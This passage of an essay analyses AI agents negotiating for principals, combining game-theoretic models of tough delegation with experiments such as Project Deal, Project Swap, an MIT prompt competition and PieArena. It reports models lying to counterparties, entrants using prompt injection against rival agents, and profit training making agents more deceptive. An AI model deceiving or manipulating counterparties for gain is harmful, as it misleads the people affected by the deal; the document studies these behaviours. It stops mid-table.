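When both owners use the bonus, they lose $56 between them, but their customers gain more than that. Total output rises from 20 units to 24, the price falls by $4, and the customers' surplus (the gap between what they would have paid and what they do pay) rises from $200 to $288. Owners and customers together are $32 better off. A tough agent can therefore help bystanders when it is tough on a rival. An agent that gave weight to the rival's profit and ignored the customers would produce less and charge more.

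This motive for toughness depends on having few rivals. A monopolist has nobody to influence, and one firm among hundreds is too small for the others to react to. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers' aims approach plain profit as the number of firms grows. With the numbers used here, the equilibrium bonus is still 6 with three firms, but it falls to about 2.7 with ten and 1.4 with twenty. Two large suppliers might therefore gain from intimidating each other, but a thousand people selling bicycles would gain almost nothing from it.

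An owner could also order her agent to make 14 units, but she would have to choose that number before she knew how strong demand would be. An agent with an aim can find out and adjust. People give AI agents aims instead of scripts for much the same reason. But a fixed aim works less well when conditions vary a lot. Fershtman and Judd find that owners distort their managers' aims less when the two firms' costs fluctuate separately, because a fixed weight on sales then suits few of the situations the manager will meet.

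### When a softer agent earns more

Now suppose the two firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. If one firm cuts its price, its rival cuts too, but if it raises its price, the rival can safely do the same. Each owner wants the rival to expect high prices from her, so she wants an agent that is visibly reluctant to undercut. Fershtman and Judd show that owners in this market discourage sales instead of rewarding them.

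Say that each firm sells 60 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own margin over cost, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's margin. If both agents maximise profit, both charge $15 above cost. In place of a bonus, each owner can impose a penalty of $4 per unit sold, which makes her agent softer. With both penalties the margins rise to $18. Setting the original profit to 100 allows a comparison with the quantity example:

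| Agents' aims | Competing on quantity, bonus of 6 | Competing on price, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Only the first owner changes her agent's aim | 112 and 64 | 102 and 110 |
| Both change their agents' aims | 72 and 72 | 112 and 112 |

The softer agent now pays whatever the rival does. Both owners gain, and the customers pay $3 more per unit.

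Whether a tougher agent helps depends on how the other side reacts. Firms that compete on quantity respond to an aggressive rival by cutting output, while firms that compete on price respond by cutting their own prices. Haggling could resemble either. The seller's agent may concede when the buyer's agent holds firm, or it may answer each hard offer with a harder one. Toughness helps the principal in the first case and hurts him in the second, so he would need to know how the other side's agent reacts before choosing which kind to send.

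### If the other side can't see the instructions

In these examples, each agent knows the other's aims. If the first owner's bonus in the quantity game is hidden, the rival expects an ordinary profit-maximising agent and keeps making 10 units. An agent with a bonus of 6 then makes 13, the price drops to $7 above cost, and the first owner earns $91 instead of $100. The bonus made money in the earlier example only because the rival knew about it and cut back.

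Announcing the bonus doesn't help if the rival can't verify it. If the rival believed the announcement and cut back to 8 units, the owner would make the most profit, $121, by secretly dropping the bonus and making 11 units. The rival can work this out, so it should ignore the announcement.

The economist Michael Katz found in 1991 that secret contracts lose much of their power to commit, though not always all of it. Selection leads to a similar result. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) describes a model by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) in which preferences spread according to the payoffs they produce. When people meet at random and can't see one another's preferences, the preferences that survive are those for one's own payoff. But Alger and Weibull point out that altruism or even spite can be advantageous if others know about it.

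Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption that managers know one another's incentives. They argue that employment contracts rarely change, so managers would learn their rivals' aims from experience, and that every owner wants her own manager's aims to be known. This defence is weaker for an AI agent's prompt, which can change from one negotiation to the next.

The other side may be able to learn how the model behind an agent bargains, because a developer may leave a model unchanged for months and anyone with access to it can practise against it a thousand times before the real negotiation. This practice is less informative the more a prompt can change the model's behaviour. Knowing which model they face lets the other side predict almost everything if it concedes at the same pace whatever its instructions, but little if it will follow any instruction. Current models are probably somewhere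 in between. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a number in the prompt had a very large effect on the split, but that each company's models also kept their own bargaining style.

Another problem arises when rivals can see the model but not the prompt. If half of a model's users secretly add the bonus of 6, a rival who sees only the model's name plans for the average user and makes 9 units. Users with the bonus earn about $101, while those without it earn about $110, because the rival cuts its output against them too. The model's tough reputation helps all its users a little, but it helps those without the bonus most. Each user then has a reason to drop the bonus, and as users do so, the reputation fades.

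A developer can avoid this by training the disposition into the model so that no user can remove it. This works for gentle dispositions as well as tough ones. Anthropic's published rule that Claude should be honest with the other side is a visible instruction of the kind Schelling described, provided Claude follows it even when a user tells it not to. A counterparty who trusts the rule can believe Claude's claim about a bicycle's brakes without checking them.

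### A bigger share of fewer deals

In a haggle, toughness has a cost that didn't appear in the output game, because the other side can leave. A principal's expected gain is

chance of a deal × share of the surplus

A moderate agent that closes 95% of its negotiations and takes half the surplus earns 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 of the surplus on average, while a tougher one that closes 80% and takes 58% earns 0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464. For the bicycle with $60 of surplus, that is $28.50 against $27.84. With a 58% share, the tougher agent would have to close about 82% of its negotiations to match the moderate one.

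The gap is small and easy to misread. On completed deals, the tougher agent's user gains $34.80 and the moderate agent's user gains $30. Someone who compares only completed purchases, as friends do when they tell each other what they paid, will conclude that the tougher agent is better. Choosing agents this way therefore favours more toughness than users would want if they also counted the deals they lost.

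A tough agent also does better when the other side knows it is tough. Some impasses happen because the other side holds out for a concession that the tough agent will never make. If the seller knew this from the start, the price would be the same, but the closing rate might be 90% instead of 80%. The tough agent would then earn 0.522, more than the moderate one.

An impasse also does less harm when the agent can try another seller. If each agent can start again with one new seller after a failure, the moderate agent's expected gain rises to 0.499 and the tough agent's to 0.557. AI agents make it easy to find and approach other sellers, which could make toughness more profitable than it was when people had to travel to each one. But sellers can find other buyers just as easily, so they would probably walk away from a tough buyer sooner.

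In a bargaining model by Rasmusen, each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The result is an even split, because the player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to push harder. An even split can still be wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent's share equals its part of the two agents' combined toughness, and that the chance of a breakdown is half their combined toughness. Each agent's best choice is then 0.5. They split the surplus equally, but half their negotiations fail, so each expects only 25% of it. If both could hold their toughness to 0.1, each would expect 45%.

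In Rasmusen's model, a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. This may give large firms an advantage over households, because one failed negotiation matters little to a firm with thousands of suppliers but may matter a lot to a family buying a home.

### Meeting again

Repeated dealing can get principals out of the dilemma. Return to the two owners who each earn $100 without bonuses. They adopt a simple rule: neither uses the bonus as long as the other hasn't, and after the first violation both use it for good. An owner who breaks the rule earns $112 once and $72 in every later round. Let δ be the weight she puts on the next round relative to this one, which combines her patience with the chance that the two will meet again. She keeps to the rule if

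100 ≥ 112(1 − δ) + 72δ

or

δ ≥ (112 − 100) / (112 − 72) = 0.3

A perfectly patient owner would cooperate as long as the chance of another round was at least 30%. This low threshold assumes that the rival notices a violation at once. If the rival needs two rounds to notice, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.3, so the weight on the future (δ) has to be at least about 0.55. Violations are hard to spot when prompts are private, because weak demand could also lower the price.

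In this market, cooperation between the owners hurts their customers, who lose the extra output. The same four payoffs could also describe two firms that trade with each other regularly and can each be honest or misleading about quality. They earn $100 each if both are honest and $72 each if both mislead. If only one misleads, it earns $112 and the other earns $64. Repeated trade then supports honesty, which need not hurt any customer.

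Repeated negotiation can also encourage toughness. Schelling notes that a negotiator can refuse to concede on the grounds that the other side would expect more concessions in every later negotiation. This claim is more convincing from a party that has many deals at stake. A union that bargains with several employers can stake its reputation on holding firm, while a company that deals with no other union can't. A retailer's purchasing agent can likewise stake its reputation, unlike a person who is selling one bicycle.

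Most people who trade through AI agents will never meet again, so any discipline has to come from third parties who hear how an agent behaved. They can use that information only if the agent keeps the same identity from one deal to the next. For a household, this identity is more likely to be the agent's provider than the person, since a provider may take part in thousands of deals a day. The provider resembles Schelling's insurance company, which has a reputation to protect even when its customer does not. But if each user writes her own prompt, a dishonest user damages the reputation of everyone else who uses the same agent.

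Other people must also have records they can read and trust. Schelling observes that negotiators who stake their reputation on firmness need both their opening position and the final outcome to be public. A reputation for honesty requires more, because someone has to establish that the frame was not cracked. Third parties can't check private chats between agents unless a marketplace keeps the transcripts.

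The record must then affect whom people deal with. If everyone who reads it can refuse a cheat, and refusal leaves the cheat with $50 instead of $72, the weight on the future needed to deter cheating drops from 0.3 to about 0.19. If the cheat can find a partner who hasn't read the record, nothing deters it. Traders also can't punish a cheat if they have to accept whichever agent a platform assigns.

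None of this holds if agents can get new identities for little or nothing. An agent that misleads its partner, drops its name and returns under another earns $112 every round, while an honest agent earns $100, however patient either one is. To remove the advantage, each new name has to cost at least $12, whether through a fee, a deposit or worse terms for a while. Honest newcomers have to pay this too. The problem is worse with software agents, because one operator can open a hundred accounts as easily as one, and nobody can tell from a new name which model or prompt is behind it.

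### When like meets like

When a population is large and well mixed and nobody can see anyone else's aims, selection favours selfishness. Alger and Weibull kept aims private but had people meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Selection then favours a specific mixture of self-interest and morality, and they call people with such preferences *homo moralis*.

Write π(x, y) for the payoff of someone who does x when the other person does y. A *homo moralis* chooses x to maximise

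(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is her actual payoff. The second is what she would get if the other person did the same as she does, which makes it a version of Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. The moral weight κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish person, to 1. The index of assortativity, σ, measures how much more often people of one type meet that type than people of another type do. The main result is that selection favours κ = σ.

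Suppose nearly everybody does x and a few newcomers do y. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so her average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y). A *homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises this same expression. If x is already the choice that maximises it, no newcomer can do better by doing something else.

Brothers and sisters have a σ of one half, because a child who inherits a rare trait from one parent shares it with each sibling half the time, while a child without the trait almost never has a sibling with it. In a large market where people meet at random, σ is 0. Alger and Weibull therefore expect the same person to be quite moral at home and quite selfish in the market.

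For the two trading firms, a rare dishonest firm among honest ones earns 112(1 − σ) + 72σ on average. This is less than the honest firms' $100 if σ is above 0.3, the same figure as for repeated dealing. In both cases the $12 gain from cheating has to be small compared with the $40 the cheat loses when it meets a partner who does the same. (If firms can also cheat only some of the time, completely honest behaviour needs a σ of at least one third.)

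A popular AI model does not by itself produce a high σ, so we can't conclude that selection favours fully moral agents just because the same model often negotiates for both sides. If 95% of people use one model and meet at random, its users face it 95% of the time, but so do the users of every other model. σ is the difference between those two rates, which here is zero.

Assortativity would be higher on a platform that supplied agents to both buyers and sellers, though the result would depend on how the platform compared versions of its agent. Alger and Weibull give a similar example from business schools. In a class of 100, new teaching changes the ethics of 40 students, and half the graduates go into business with a classmate. The index of assortativity is then (39/99) × 0.5, or about 0.2.

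In a variant of the example with a platform instead of a class, 100 users do half their deals with each other, and the platform gives 40 of them a new, ruthless version of the agent. With the firms' payoffs, those 40 earn about $104 a deal, while the 60 who still have the honest version earn about $93. The ruthless version seems better, so the platform gives it to everybody. Its users now meet ruthless agents in half their deals and earn $92 on average, less than the $100 they earned before the test. If the platform had compared full adoption with no adoption, σ would have been 0.5 and the honest version would have earned more.

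Prompts reduce assortativity further. Writing a harsher prompt doesn't make a person more likely to meet others with harsh prompts, even if everyone uses the same model. So σ is near 0 for selection among prompts, even where it might not be for selection among models. It also matters less that both sides run the same model when prompts can change its behavior more.

Alger and Weibull also assume that everyone is equally likely to be in either role. This is roughly true of people who buy and sell second-hand goods, who benefit as sellers from agents that treat sellers well. But it is false of supermarkets and their suppliers, because a supermarket chain that only buys gains nothing from an agent that would treat it well if it were the seller.

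If people can see which group others belong to, the theory predicts some morality towards their own group and none towards outsiders. By analogy, AI agents would deal fairly with agents from the same provider and exploit the rest. The theory also assumes that people cannot choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) treats this as a serious gap, because preferences affect who deals with whom, and proposes a general model that includes this effect. Sellers who can refuse ruthless agents would create the assortativity that a random market lacks, but they would first have to recognise those agents.

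The result is in some dispute. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the result. It also reports that the result fails if people can randomise their choices or settle into different roles. With randomised choices, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Alger and Weibull's 2018 review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, still concludes that selection favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

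The difference between altruism and this kind of morality matters in practice. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which two people each choose A or B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. In a country where everyone insists on A, a selfish visitor chooses B, because 1 is better than nothing, and the local she meets gets 2. An altruist does the same. A fully moral visitor picks at random, because that would be best if both people did it, so the local she meets gets only 1 on average and would rather have met the selfish visitor.

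This kind of morality also doesn't take bystanders into account. If the two firms that set prices both had fully moral agents, each agent would choose the price that would be best for the firms if both charged it. That price is $30 above cost, twice the markup selfish agents charge. Selection for morality between rivals could therefore lead firms to price like a cartel.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found something different in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used simple economic games to train GPT-4o, by now an old model, to act as either a selfish agent or a moral one (*homo moralis*), then had the agents set prices in a market with two firms. When the prompts emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. When the prompts encouraged collusion, both charged more than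 the competitive price, but the moral version still charged less than the selfish one. The original GPT-4o, which had been excessively cooperative in the games, charged customers the most under both kinds of prompt. Perhaps the moral training generalised from the games to the treatment of customers.

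## Do agents told to bargain hard get better deals?

Theory does not settle whether a tough agent earns its principal more than a moderate one, but experiments with language models give some idea of the size of the difference. Overall, telling an agent to be aggressive seems to change its results less than running it on a better model does, but some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

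### A market in colleagues' belongings

The experiment closest to ordinary life is Project Deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers went into their agents' prompts. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without human help. With $100 to spend for each employee, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

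Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and nobody knew which one until after a survey. The instructions stayed the same in all four copies, so Anthropic could compare the prices different models got for the same item.

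In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so getting better prices didn't mean making fewer deals. Anthropic warns that it assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the gaps may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding promising trades, not just at haggling.

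Some employees asked for a tough agent. One wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," while another worried about seeming like a haggler to his coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for an aggressive agent. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and after Anthropic adjusted for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers, but chance could easily explain this difference too.

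Aggression may still have had an effect. The table gives each estimate with a rough 95% range, calculated from the p-values Anthropic reports.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Price a seller gets | +$2.68 (0.30 to 5.10) | +$0.95 (−0.80 to 2.70) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (−4.40 to −0.50) | +$0.56 (−3.30 to 4.50) |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to 18.1) |

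The ranges in the two columns overlap in every row. An aggressive buyer might really save $3 per item, which is more than the average saving from Opus. So Project Deal shows that the model matters, but it can't establish that the model matters more than the instructions do. (The range for aggressive sellers is especially rough. Anthropic describes that regression as one on the share of the gap between asking price and minimum price, but gives the result in dollars.)

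The adjustment for asking prices is also debatable. Suppose an aggressive seller asks $95 for her bicycle where a gentler one would have asked $70. The high opening price is itself a form of hard bargaining, so adjusting for it removes part of what hard bargaining earns. But the adjustment is right if the people who wanted aggressive agents asked more because they owned better things. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same people chose both the prices and the tone. The results do suggest that an aggressive tone adds little on top of a high asking price.

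Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck," and Claude kept up the act in every message. But an agent can talk like a cowboy without turning down any offers, so Claude may follow instructions about style very well and still concede at its usual pace. When the cowboy agent tried to buy the folding bicycle in an all-Opus market, it said that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, the cowboy offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed $65 as a compromise, which the cowboy accepted at once.

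The setting was also mild. The participants were volunteers who would see one another at work, they were spending their employer's money, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. An aggressive instruction might matter more between two companies arguing over a supply contract.

### Losing without noticing

Before anyone knew which market was real, participants ranked the four sets of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If each person had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants rated individual deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides.

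This is less surprising given how small the total difference was. With 186 deals among 69 people, each person took part in between five and six deals as buyer or seller, so a gap of about $2.50 per deal comes to roughly $14 per person. What the agent bought could easily matter more than that, as with the employee whose agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

These participants also knew far more than most customers would, because they could see what had happened in all four markets. If people can hardly detect the difference between a company's best model and its smallest, they are unlikely to notice the smaller difference that a ruthless instruction might make.

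### Ruthless agents and secondhand books

In Project Deal, participants decided who got an aggressive agent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then tried to swap the books for ones the employees would enjoy more. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so it could isolate the effect of the instructions.

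According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a book that ranked lower for their own user twice as often as the ruthless ones did. Even so, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, whereas Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents.

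Clubic doesn't give the range of the score, so comparing the two figures is safer than interpreting either one alone. By that comparison, the choice of model mattered six times as much as the choice of instructions. Anthropic also reports that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The score used Claude's ranking of the books for each person, so an agent did well if it got a book that Claude *thought* its user would like. To check these rankings, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared the answers with the agent's ranking. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. If the books on the trading floor were similar to these ten, users would have preferred the old book in about 39 of every 100 swaps that their agents considered improvements.

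A ruthless agent therefore had only a rough idea of what its user wanted, and the score probably overstates what the user gained. Opus's advantage shrinks for the same reason, unless Opus is also better at guessing what people like. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the participants, and less because of how the agents traded. Someone who wants a good book might gain more by talking to the agent for longer than by telling it to bargain harder.

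Cooperative agents can make twice as many sacrifices as ruthless ones and still score only slightly lower, if sacrifices are rare. As a made-up example, suppose that a ruthless agent accepts a worse book 5% of the time and a cooperative one 10% of the time, and that each worse book lowers the agent's score by 0.4 points. The cooperative agent then scores 0.02 points lower on average than the ruthless one (the extra 5% times 0.4).

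Agents also had less room to bargain hard because they swapped books instead of using money. An agent haggling over a bicycle can keep holding out for another $5, while an agent offered one novel for another can mostly just accept, refuse or look for a different swap. Telling agents to be ruthless could therefore help more in a market with prices than it did here.

### Friendly prompts and forceful ones

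The prompt-writing competition at MIT provides better evidence on how agents bargain over money and contracts. It drew entrants from more than 40 countries and led to a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the method in detail in an earlier version of the paper, which reports about 120,000 negotiations instead of the final 180,000.

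Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the agents differed only in their prompts. Entrants could test their prompts against one another and revise them based on the results. In the final round, each agent faced all the others in three kinds of negotiation. One was only about the price of a chair. The other two, over a lease and a job contract, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. For example, a job candidate who cares mostly about the start date might accept a slightly lower salary to get the date she wants.

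To measure warmth, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, read each prompt and score it from 0 to 100 for how much it stressed being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. Each agent also had a score for dominance, which is close to what most people would call assertiveness. The analysis then fitted an equation of the form

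outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

where b shows how the outcome changes with warmth among agents that are equally dominant, and c does the same for dominance.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in every type of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more for themselves and created more value for the two sides together. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. The warm agents did well overall because fewer of their negotiations left them with nothing. We can't tell from the completed deals whether dominant agents also earned more once their failed negotiations are included.

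The counterparties of warm agents also reported being more satisfied. These counterparties were AI agents too, and they rated their experience with a questionnaire designed for human negotiators. It isn't obvious what satisfaction means for a software agent, but the agents' ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of people who negotiated with some of the same agents.

None of this shows that adding friendly words to a prompt will get better results. People chose how warm to make their prompts, and someone who thought about the other side's needs may also have thought harder about the rest of the negotiation. Their prompt might also explain how to prepare, when to walk away and how to trade one issue for another. The equation includes only warmth and dominance, so its estimate of warmth's effect would include the effects of that advice. A warm prompt may also tell the agent to reach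 an agreement, which would raise the number of deals even if the agent were rude.

The large number of negotiations doesn't help with this problem, because each agent kept the same prompt throughout. The 120,000 negotiations therefore cover at most 253 different prompts, one per entrant. A better test would add or remove the friendly sentences in these prompts and rerun the negotiations. Repeating the test with stronger models would also be useful, since GPT-4o-mini may respond more to friendliness than they do.

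The winning entry relied on preparation, combining human negotiators' planning methods with techniques specific to language models. Some other entrants used prompt injection against their opponents. The competition judged agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, the other side's satisfaction and how few turns they needed. An agent that got as much money as it could but left the other side furious would therefore have been a poor entry, although a company that looked only at its own savings might have been happy with it.

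### What lying earns

Some agents bargain ruthlessly without being told to. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business-school course and collected more than 25,000 negotiations. The models got their role and private information but no instruction to be aggressive, so the results show how they behave by default. The study also used the transcripts to measure how often each model lied and how good a reputation it would have earned.

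| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11% |
| Grok 3 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% |

Agents that lied more than their opponents got a larger share of the surplus. The paper calls this association strong, but the effect was small. An increase of one unit in the difference between two agents' lie rates went with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the surplus. If lie rates run from 0 to 1, as the percentages suggest, one unit is the difference between an agent that never lies and one that always does. The difference in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would then correspond to about 0.9 percentage points, or about 55 cents of the $60 surplus on the bicycle.

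We also don't know whether lying produced even this gain. An agent that pushes for a better price may lie along the way, but it might have got the same price without lying. Grok 4 got competitive results while lying much less than most of its rivals.

Reputation had a larger association with the split. Scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.65 across models, and an agent that scored 0.1 higher than its counterpart tended to get a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. Being pleasant may reduce an agent's share. Alternatively, a large share may cause a bad reputation, because people who lose money think worse of whoever took it.

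A comparison between models suggests that an agent can bargain well without being unpleasant. GPT-5 was the clear winner when the agents haggled over a single price, yet it and GPT-5.2 had the best reputations of any models. GPT-5 also reached a deal 96% of the time, second only to Grok 4.1 Fast. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the worst reputation and reached the fewest deals (79%). As with Opus in Project Deal, a more capable model can get a better price without losing more sales.

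GPT-5 also did well against people. When business students tried to sell it a property at the end of a negotiation course, it got 60% of the surplus on average, though some of this may be because it was always the buyer. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students got slightly more than GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in negotiations over price alone. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rate rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss has to rely on stories about costs, deadlines and rival offers, which the other side can't check. If so, dishonest agents are especially likely to appear in ordinary haggling over secondhand goods.

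The same experiments show that instructions can matter a great deal when they help an agent think. In one version, the model had to follow added steps to work out what the other side knew and wanted, then plan its next move. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, these steps raised their joint surplus from 80% to 90% of the maximum. Pairs of students averaged 87%. GPT-5, which had already reached 96%, barely improved. The steps also did not significantly increase GPT-5's share when it haggled with students over the property.

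In December 2026, Yale publicised a newer analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports Yale's claim that the analysis offers some of the clearest answers yet about which model comes out ahead and why. Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement, so we can't tell from it whether the winner was tougher, more honest or just better at arithmetic.

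### Why toughness paid in some experiments and not in others

The experiments did not test the same thing, and this explains some of the disagreement between them.

| Experiment | Who decided how tough an agent was | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Deal | The participants | Prices and number of sales | No clear gain beyond that of a higher asking price |
| Anthropic's Project Swap | The experimenters | How highly Claude ranked the book for its user | A small gain for ruthless agents |
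| The competition by Vaccaro and colleagues | The entrants | Value claimed, deals reached, satisfaction | Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals, but warm ones reached more deals |
| PieArena, by Zhu and colleagues | Nobody, since models acted by default | Share of the surplus | A very small gain for agents that lied more |

Hard bargaining looks best in the experiments when only completed deals are counted. Counting failed negotiations as zero makes it look worse, as expected given the risk of an impasse.

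The effect of telling an agent to be tough also depends on what the instruction specifies. The patience figure in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had a large effect, and it bears directly on whether an agent should accept the current offer, while "negotiate hard" leaves the agent to decide what counts as hard. The higher asking prices in Project Deal fit this pattern, since they were also numbers and accounted for most of what aggressive sellers seemed to gain.

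This may help explain why Project Deal seems to conflict with the work of Imas and colleagues, who found that an agent's results depended heavily on who wrote its instructions. Anthropic acknowledges the tension. But Imas and colleagues looked at all the differences between people's prompts. Project Deal's analysis considered only whether each person had asked for aggression in their interview, so prompts could matter a lot even if asking for aggression does not.

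Another difference from real markets is that bad behaviour had few consequences after the deal. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments in the 1980s, which inspired the MIT competition, had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. A program that cheated could expect its opponent to retaliate in later rounds. Agents in the MIT competition could respond to each other during a negotiation, but then they moved on to the next opponent. An unhappy counterparty could lower an agent's score with the judges but couldn't refuse to deal with it again. In PieArena, a bad reputation had no effect on later negotiations.

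Project Deal was a partial exception, because each agent dealt with many others in the same channel and the participants were coworkers. This may have led some of them to ask for gentler agents. Ruthless bargaining would probably bring smaller gains than it did in these experiments where agents meet again.

### Did Claude refuse to be ruthless?

Another possible reason for the small effects Anthropic found is that it trains Claude to be honest and considerate to the other party in a negotiation. A Claude agent told to be ruthless may therefore refuse to lie, threaten or mislead. If so, the experiments only compared hard and soft bargaining by polite agents, and we can infer little from them about an agent that will do anything for a better price.

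Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the available evidence is mixed. The instructions in Project Swap clearly had some effect, because cooperative agents accepted worse books twice as often as ruthless ones. But perhaps the instructions made the cooperative agents kinder than usual, while the ruthless ones acted much as Claude always does. A third group given neither instruction would help show which group's behavior had changed.

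The MIT competition is some evidence that training can weaken the effect of an instruction. Its organisers chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it had followed prompts more faithfully in their tests than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried, and dominant prompts were associated with larger shares of completed deals. However, the competition differed from Anthropic's experiments in many other ways. PieArena is evidence against this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's training did not stop it from lying often in a business-school exercise, even without an instruction to be ruthless. It might have behaved better if it had been acting for a real person.

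A developer could settle the question by giving the same ruthless instruction to two versions of a model, one with its usual training in how to treat others and one without that training. It would need to record opening offers, concessions and lies separately, because the training might prevent lies without changing the offers.

The answer affects how selection would work. If users can make any model ruthless by telling it to be, ruthless prompts can spread among users without anyone changing models. But if a model doesn't comply, users who want a ruthless agent have to switch to another company's model, and the loss of customers would put direct pressure on developers.

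### How much pressure this puts on the market

Suppose that ruthlessness really does raise an agent's share of the surplus by 0.02, and that a better model raises it by 0.12. This is a generous reading of Project Swap, whose score did not measure shares of the surplus. In the earlier market, where prosocial agents earn 0.50 and ruthless ones 0.52, a ruthless prompt would need about 117 rounds of selection to spread from 1% of users to half. A better model, earning 0.62, would need about 21 rounds to spread as far.

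If people reconsider their agents once a month, the ruthless prompt would take almost ten years to reach half the market. No model is likely to last that long. Less than five months after Project Deal, Anthropic was already calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier model". Each new model changes which prompts work best, so a slightly more profitable prompt may lose its advantage long before it becomes common. Among households, the way the most capable models bargain seems likely to matter more than which prompts earn a little extra, because people who switch to a more capable model also get its way of bargaining.

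A company that tests its agents automatically could select agents much faster. The organisers of the MIT competition ran their simulations overnight. They estimated from the preliminary round that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to pick the same winner at least 95% of the time. Telling apart two agents that differ by only 0.02 takes many more negotiations, but simulated ones cost little to run. At one round of selection each night, 117 rounds would take less than four months.

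The company would still have to decide what to reward. If it rewarded agents for their average price in completed deals, the MIT results suggest it would end up with more dominant agents. If it also counted failed negotiations, and mostly negotiated complicated contracts, it might end up with warmer ones. And if it tested its agents only against other agents that don't remember past negotiations, it wouldn't learn whether ruthless agents drive away customers or suppliers.

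## Does training agents for profit make them deceive the other side?

Besides comparing prompts, a company that wants better negotiators can train the model on how much money it makes. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with a small model, it got much better prices but scored lower on honesty. Training for profit therefore seems to make agents more deceptive, at least in simple haggles. It is less clear whether the deception led to the better prices. If it did, competition would work against any developer who tried to train it away. Otherwise, developers could remove it at little cost to users.

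### Knowing more and earning less

The buyers and sellers in this experiment haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice, a bar of soap or a can of tuna. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly draw a reservation price for each side, with the buyer's always above the seller's, so a deal can benefit both. In each round, both agents send a message and name a price at the same time. As soon as the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. For example, a buyer who offers $2.00 for rice when the seller asks $1.80 pays $1.90. If six rounds pass without a match, both sides get nothing.

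The researchers tell each agent its own limit. In some conditions they also tell it the other side's limit, and in others they tell it only the range from which they drew that limit. The table shows how five untrained models did in each condition when each bargained against a copy of itself.

| Who knows the other side's limit | Buyer's average share of the surplus |
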